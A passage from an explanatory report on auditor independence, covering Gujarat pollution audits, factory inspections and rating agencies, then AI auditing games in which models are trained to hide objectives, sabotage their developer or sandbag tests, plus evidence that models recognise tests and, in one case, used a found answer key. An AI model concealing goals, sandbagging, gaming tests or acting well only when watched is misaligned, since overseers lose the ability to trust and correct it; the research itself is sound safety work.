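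The last row is calculated from the first two using Bayes' rule, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. When auditors reported a reading as compliant, the chance that it was a violation fell only from 44% to 34% under the old system, but from 38% to 8% under the reformed one.

The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors at the reformed plants still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. But firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 audit firms did in the second year, reported more violations at the plants where the reform applied. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. When these firms' readings were compared directly with the re-checks, the improvement was smaller and too imprecise to rule out chance.

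About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' emissions and found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports the reduction as 28% and applies it to both air and water pollutants. In the original analysis, however, the fall came mostly from water, and the change in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

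The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

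### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because each plant received all of them or none. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would not work alone. Higher pay without re-checks could become extra profit for the auditor or a discount for the plant. Re-checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, since lenient auditors would still win business. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

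The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests the bonus mattered, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too, though the researchers call this result tentative. They have no separate estimates for random assignment and central payment, so the experiment does not show that changing who pays the auditor is enough on its own.

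The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Gujarat's board adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the board approved changes in 2012 and cited the research in its revised scheme of January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. The new rules also require checks on the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

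### Inspections of suppliers' factories

Many brands hire inspectors to look for child labour, blocked fire exits or illegally low wages at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, and its inspectors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

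When the factory or its agent paid, inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. These comparisons are between audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain them. Inspectors who had taken more of the company's training courses also recorded more violations.

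However, nobody assigned the payers at random or re-checked the factories, so a lower count could mean a more lenient inspector or a factory that had improved. Brands usually decided who would pay, and people at the auditing company said a factory's record did not affect the choice. Some factories paid because they wanted a certificate, and when Short and colleagues left out audits that followed outside certification schemes, the difference fell from 8% to about 6%.

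The effect looks small compared with the one in Gujarat, though the two measures are not directly comparable. One possible reason is that the factories often paid for an audit without controlling it, since the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect. In Gujarat's old system, the plants chose and paid their auditors.

### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the US energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

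The Enron case shows how bad the outcome can be, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Andersen had several reasons to please Enron, including the audit fee itself, and people are more likely to remember a disaster than auditors who sold consulting to honest clients. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent US history that reputation, which might have been expected to restrain a large firm like Andersen, doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, even in markets with few auditors.

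In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of US public companies under a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, but those companies still paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

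Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave high ratings to many bundles of loans that later failed. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give more direct evidence of bias. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

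In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which borrowers had to pay upfront. An agency could then collect its fee even if the borrower disliked the rating, but the borrower could still give its next contract to another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the additional services agencies could sell. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

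### Remedies proposed for AI

AI evaluators face a similar conflict, but they depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues warn that the need for access may discourage harsh findings even if the developer pays no fee. The plants in Gujarat had much less power to shut auditors out, because the law required an audit.

The other complication is that no instrument measures AI safety the way a meter measures pollution. A second team can catch invented results by repeating an AI evaluator's tests, and the same kind of check would have exposed much of the cheating in Gujarat. But an evaluator can also be lenient by choosing easy tests or ending its search for problems early, and repeating the same tests would then confirm its clean report.

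**Pooled fees.** Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. The leading AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each at mid-2025 spending levels. The central pool in Gujarat only partly supports the idea, because the researchers raised that money for the study and the polluters did not contribute. A handful of AI companies would supply most of a voluntary fund, and any of them could threaten to leave if it disliked the assessors. A compulsory levy would avoid this. The fund would also have trouble setting a fair fee. The researchers in Gujarat could add up sampling and laboratory charges, but nobody knows how many hours it takes to find a hidden flaw in a model. If the fund paid too little, assessors would have the same reason to cut corners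 as auditors had in the old Gujarat market.

**Assignment by a third party.** A company could keep paying for its audits while an outside body chose the auditor, as in Gujarat since 2015. The experiment there supports this indirectly, since it tested assignment together with other changes that would probably have been weaker without it. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to take the same readings. There are only a few hundred full-time AI evaluators in total, and they tend to specialise, for example in biological risks or deception, so a lottery would have few suitable candidates. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where that learning takes a lot of effort.

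Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors, so that none stays with one company too long. California already requires companies to change the verifier of their greenhouse gas reports every six years. Factory inspectors report fewer violations when they return to a site they have inspected before, which gives rotation some support. But in Gujarat, which had a three-year limit, false reporting was still widespread while plants could choose the next auditor.

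Donors and governments can pay evaluators without taking money from the companies under test, so their funding resembles the pool in Gujarat more closely than an industry fund would. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Governments can spend more. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. But public money does not guarantee good inspection. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because people thought the government's own inspections had failed. Neither kind of funding gives evaluators a right of access, so they may still hesitate to offend a developer.

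**Insurers as clients.** An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices, among other things. The factory audits give this remedy some modern support, since inspectors found more when a brand whose reputation was at risk paid for the audit. But boilers failed one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn from the losses. A severe AI failure could hit many customers at once, with no earlier case to help set the premium. Insurers may prefer to exclude such risks from their policies, and would then have little reason to pay for audits of them. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance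 would need clear liability laws to work.

Some assessors come from AI companies and may still hold shares that they cannot sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from AI companies to assessors or the other way. The evidence for this is thin, because the factory study suggests that familiarity makes inspectors more lenient but covers repeat visits, not changes of employer. A cooling-off period also doesn't address shares, which the assessor would have to sell or disclose. Long bans could shrink an already small pool of assessors, since many of the people who understand the newest systems have worked for the companies that built them.

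Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit like the PCAOB that would set standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. Gujarat's experience supports this idea but suggests that the power to revoke accreditation is not enough without routine checks. Its board could already strike off dishonest auditors under the old system, but auditors had little to fear while nobody routinely checked their readings. Re-checks made false reports much easier to detect.

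An AI oversight body could inspect an auditor's working papers and re-run its tests, but it would have more trouble telling how many flaws the auditor had missed. Two competent teams might reach different conclusions about the same model, and auditors paid bonuses for agreeing could learn to copy each other. Paying for each reported flaw would encourage them to exaggerate. Duflo and colleagues mention a possible solution from a theoretical paper by the economist Rahman, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In an AI audit, that would mean planting a fault in a model.

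## Experiments in which auditors look for planted faults

AI researchers have tested auditors by planting faults in models. In a blind auditing experiment, one team trains a language model to have a hidden fault, such as a bias, and auditors examine the model without knowing what the fault is. The first team can score the auditors because it knows the fault. Researchers call these experiments "auditing games" and the models with planted faults "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

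### Four human teams and one hidden objective

A group led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The group gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models to get high scores, whether or not its answers were good. Reward models are AI models that score another model's answers during training. A biased one might, for example, give higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature.

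Other researchers later rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) outlines its training. The model learned from invented documents and from demonstrations of the behaviour. A further stage trained it not to disclose the objective, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one answer in each pair. The resulting model had dozens of related habits that all served one goal, so an auditor could easily notice one habit and miss the goal.

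*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. One technique from the game was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but four is a very small sample. Even if the teams were typical of competent auditors, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same faulty model, so the game couldn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm about a sound one.

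### Automated auditors

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of single attempts, and 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many attempts. Bricken and colleagues report that the data search and the interpretability tools were key to its successes. A second agent, which builds safety evaluations, succeeded 88% of the time, and a third, which does broad red-teaming, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic has since used such agents in its audits of Claude models.

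*AuditBench* extended the method to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B and made four versions of each. The faults include constantly flattering the user, slightly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the fault. Many of the models then revealed their fault when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of answers that hid the fault, while the tougher one also penalised answers that revealed it.

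The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the fault. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
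|---|---|---|
| The model continues raw text; a helper AI writes many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message; same helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The model finishes an answer that someone else began; same helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three techniques without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | Black-box | 30.9% |
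| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent often did worse with an extra tool than with none. Honesty steering made models falsely confess to misconduct, and the agent followed these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model only about a third as many questions. The agent also ignored useful tools, and never tried raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

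Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One planted fault was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduces the expected test results. An interpretability tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault. These failures reflect the agent's limits more than those of white-box access, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools.

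White-box tools did help with some models. The agent found one fault, scepticism towards AI regulation, in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a tool that splits internal activity into readable features, and 14 of 16 with a second AI model trained to describe that activity in words. Two of the black-box techniques with a helper each found it in 15 of 16.

How the researchers trained the models mattered even more than which tool the agent used. With models that learned their fault from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time averaged over all tools, and 86.6% with the best tool. With models that learned from example conversations and had the tougher training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company could therefore report a very high or a very low detection rate for the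 same auditor, depending on which models it chose for the test.

Shenoy and colleagues instead trained models to describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single "introspection adapter", a small add-on to the weights, that made the copies describe the behaviours they had been trained to have. An auditor can attach the adapter to another model derived from the same base and ask about its behaviour. This requires white-box access and a lot of preparation for each base model.

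With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the lead may be as small as one point. On the rebuilt version of the model from Marks's game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never brought out the objective behind them, so an auditor relying on the adapter alone might not have been able to explain the behaviours.

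### Games that include sound models

A fair test of auditors must also include models with nothing wrong, because an auditor who suspects every model will catch every fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included such models when they tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal it. Two other versions were not trained to sabotage.

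Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, one of the study's authors, then had two hours to judge the five models, a job he also does in Anthropic's real audits. He judged all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was working against the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always detected the sabotage when assessing individual conversations, but the averages and the overall summary obscured this because the two sound models also misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the sound models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude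 models. However, faults this open are the easiest kind to find.

AISI and its partners ran a much harder game, in which auditors had to identify models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Companies use such tests to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides a dangerous ability could be released with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

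Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate, because they had one team of auditors and only ten models, including five from an easier practice game. Their red team was also trying to deceive the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, and accidental underperformance could be easier to spot. Still, the results differ greatly from those of Anthropic's game, where Bowman needed two hours to identify models that made no attempt to hide. The several auditors in Taylor's study had 80 times as long and did worse than chance against models designed to fool them.

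### When a model recognises the test

An audit can also fail when the auditor sees a model's answers but not its reasoning. In one conversation from Anthropic's game, a fictional employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur's written reasoning referred to its hidden goal, the possibility that the request was a test, and the possibility that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The model then refused, and an auditor who saw only that answer would have recorded good behaviour.

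Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this awareness "verbalised" when the model writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. Reading the reasoning is one of the main ways to detect awareness, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

Models now commonly verbalise awareness that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found in 2025 that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. The trade publication Forkast reports Apollo's figures for two later OpenAI models as 43% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Apollo's summary for Meta's Muse Spark gives no percentage, but the May 2026 entry in *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, describes the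 model's rate as the highest Apollo had yet observed. Anthropic reported about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on how such awareness affects safety claims.

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Even the fall from 43% to 16% is hard to interpret, since Sol may suspect tests less often or may just write about its suspicions less. Anthropic has looked for unwritten suspicion in a model's internal activity. It found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside digest of Anthropic's report.

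Researchers can also measure how well models tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or an assessment. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

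A model may have this ability but not use it unless prompted. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. Scores also varied with the model that produced the transcript. Li and colleagues still recommend that developers publish how recognisable each safety test is alongside its results.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Across all of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 deceived less in samples where it showed awareness. But this came from differences between the test scenarios, and within single scenarios Apollo found no consistent link. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 is more direct, because it changed the awareness itself. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing one internal representation of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior".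 The suppression could have disturbed something else in the model, but the result suggests that the ordinary tests made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Apollo Research had also begun to test Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model verbalised awareness of being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. This was more informative than a clean report, which would have let readers assume that the tests had worked.

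A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. Opus 4.6 once guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against misbehaviour reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to its report on GPT-6 Astra that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

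### From planted faults to real ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually install it with brief training on one narrow subject, which leaves traces that some tools can detect. A fault that emerges gradually over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse. Shenoy and colleagues found some support for this with two *AuditBench* faults. When they planted the faults after training the introspection adapter, the model reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the faults were already in the base model on which they trained the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

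Planting a fault clumsily can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models that follow a secret rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models had become worse at general conversation, scoring 85.7% of the original model's score. One had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no reasons when the researchers asked for them. An auditor therefore lost evidence that a normal model would have provided.

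The same researchers then planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Race-bias models that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias, but sex-bias models that had kept more of their general conversational quality showed fewer. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations. If they hold up, more realistic models are sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder, so no single correction will convert laboratory detection rates into real-world ones.

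The auditors in these games also know more than real auditors do. The *AuditBench* agent was told that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking. In the games that included sound models, two or three of the five models were faulty, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. If 10 of 1,000 models are faulty, and an auditor catches all 10 but wrongly flags one sound model in ten, the auditor will flag 109 models, of which 99 are sound.

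A developer could make the test more realistic by including models with planted faults in its routine audits without telling the auditors when. Anthropic's game came fairly close to this because it used a lighter version of the company's real procedure, but Bowman knew he was taking part in a test.

The choice of planted fault strongly affects how much a clean report is worth. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 models had a serious flaw. If an auditor found flaws at the 86.6% rate that the best *AuditBench* tool achieved on the easier models, and raised no false alarms, a clean report would cut the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, the chance would fall only to 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of their models future flawed systems will resemble.

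## What happened after audits of systems in use

To learn whether companies fix the problems auditors find, someone has to test a product on the market, publish the result and test it again later. Few people have done this with AI. Experiments with planted faults measure only how well auditors find problems. The best-documented case of retesting is an uninvited audit of face-analysis software that began in 2017. New York City and the European Union have since made some audits compulsory, so there is now a record of compulsory audits to compare with it.

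### Face analysis before and after publicity

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold software that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. None published accuracy figures on the standard tests. Those tests would have overstated the software's accuracy anyway, because about 80% of the people in one common set of photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin.

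For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted three types as lighter and three as darker. They needed only black-box access, since anyone could send photographs to the software as a customer.

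Overall, the three products were right about 88% to 94% of the time, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. IBM's software misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women, but only 3 in 1,000 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the test and at least 61% of each product's errors.

The African parliaments' portraits tended to have lower resolution, which might have explained some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa's portraits, which were comparable in quality to the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. They found the same pattern, with Microsoft's system misclassifying 24% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

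The researchers sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The last two columns below give the difference between each product's best and worst group.

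| | Darker women, error in 2017 | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 21 points | 2 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 34 points | 4 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34 points | 17 points |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | unknown | 23 points |
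| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | unknown | 31 points |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, performed much as the three named companies had a year earlier. If the whole industry had been fixing the problem on its own, these two would probably have improved too. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the named companies' largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out.

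This is good evidence that the audit mattered, though weaker than an experiment would provide. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and they may have started from a worse position. The selection of companies also wasn't random, since Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the result.

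The design also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effects of the private warning that the named companies received first and of seeing how their competitors had done. The warning did not name the other companies, but the public release named all three. IBM had a new version ready by the time the researchers presented their work in February 2018, so the prospect of publicity may have been enough to make it act. A company warned privately, with no publication to follow, might have done nothing.

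IBM's update shows why the second test had to come from outside. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software was at least 99% confident in, while the outside test counted every answer. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who uses all the answers will get the higher error rate.

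### Companies fix what the auditor tests

A company can respond to an audit by improving only its results on that audit's test. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared their photographs, but they had published their method in enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used different photographs, of 80 celebrities, and a wider set of tasks. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai.

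On the male-or-female task, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. The result for Amazon strengthens the case that audits have an effect. Amazon had the largest gap in 2018, when it was tested as a comparison. After the second audit named it, Amazon released a new version, and its gap fell from 31 points to 0.5. The two tests used different photographs, so the size of the fall is inexact. But the celebrity portraits in the later test would have to be far easier to classify to account for all of it, and Clarifai's software had a large gap on them.

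However, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points in estimating age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks under audit. Age is also a harder task, which leaves more room for groups to differ. Amazon's estimates were within eight years of the truth only 58% of the time. But Clarifai did no better on age overall and had a gap of only 11 points, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon.

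The researchers' more basic objection to treating a small gap as success was that software that labels people male or female can harm transgender people even when it meets the audit's standard, and a good score may make the practice look acceptable. In June 2020, after protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. An accuracy test cannot determine whether a company should sell a product at all, but it can contribute to that decision. These audits did so when civil rights groups and US senators cited them, though the protests probably mattered more in 2020.

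These audits are famous because they worked, and few AI audits have had such visible effects. There is less evidence for chatbots. SecureBio's refusal rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow a before-and-after comparison, but SecureBio did not test a similar company that had not faced scrutiny, and OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten Astra's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fix for the flaw in its monitoring when they reported, so that case has no follow-up measurement.

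### What New York requires of hiring tools

Uninvited auditors choose their own targets, and they may face legal trouble for testing a product without permission. A law can instead require everyone who uses a certain type of system to have it audited. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first to require bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score applicants or screen out CVs.

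An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Employers that don't comply risk a civil penalty.

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. (For tools that give a score, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median.) Suppose a tool screens 350 applicants:

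| Group | Applicants | Passed by the tool | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 150 | 78 | 52% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 50 | 22 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 50 | 14 | 28% | 0.54 |

If the auditor compared men and women without separating them by race, the rates would be 50% and 40%, and the ratio would be 0.80. That just meets the "four-fifths" rule of thumb. US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a first sign of possible discrimination. The average would hide the result for Black women, as it hid the result for darker-skinned women in the face-analysis figures. New York's rules therefore require ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately.

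The ratio is hard to interpret. In this example, passing four more Black women would raise their ratio from 0.54 to 0.69, so chance can matter a great deal in small groups. A low ratio may come from a biased tool or from differences between the people who applied, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. Equal ratios don't show that the tool picks good candidates either, because a tool that chose at random would also tend to produce nearly equal ratios.

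The rules leave much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what other evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if the public report discloses the choice. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) adds two other difficulties, the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. The law requires audits to cover race and sex but not age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software for these audits, so they know the practical problems well but also have a product to sell.

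The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.54 complies by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it. The council was relying on applicants, journalists and courts to act on the figures, so its approach depended on employers publishing them.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Researchers found few published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits.

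The law lets each employer decide whether it is covered, so the data don't show that more than 95% of employers were breaking it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a law firm's note to employers, explains that the duties apply only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. An employer whose managers make the final choice can conclude that it is exempt, even if those managers rarely depart from the software's ranking, and it doesn't have to disclose that conclusion.

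So an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, or it may have stopped using one, as some did according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It may use one and believe in good faith that its managers make the decisions. It may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and then found a reason why the law did not apply. Or it may be ignoring the law. These cases look the same from outside, and Wright and colleagues call the condition "null compliance". The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 373 employers without a report were breaking the law, to 100%, if none of them were covered.

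The same discretion makes the published audits weaker evidence. Nearly all of those in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, but Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organisations behind it, gives reasons why employers might publish only favourable results. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant to sue. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 36 of those 40 decide that they are exempt and publish nothing, the public will see 64 audits, of which 60 are good. That record would be badly misleading even if every auditor were honest and competent.

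The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to catch employers that stayed silent without good reason. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes his finding that enforcement was "ineffective" and mentions faults in how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate.

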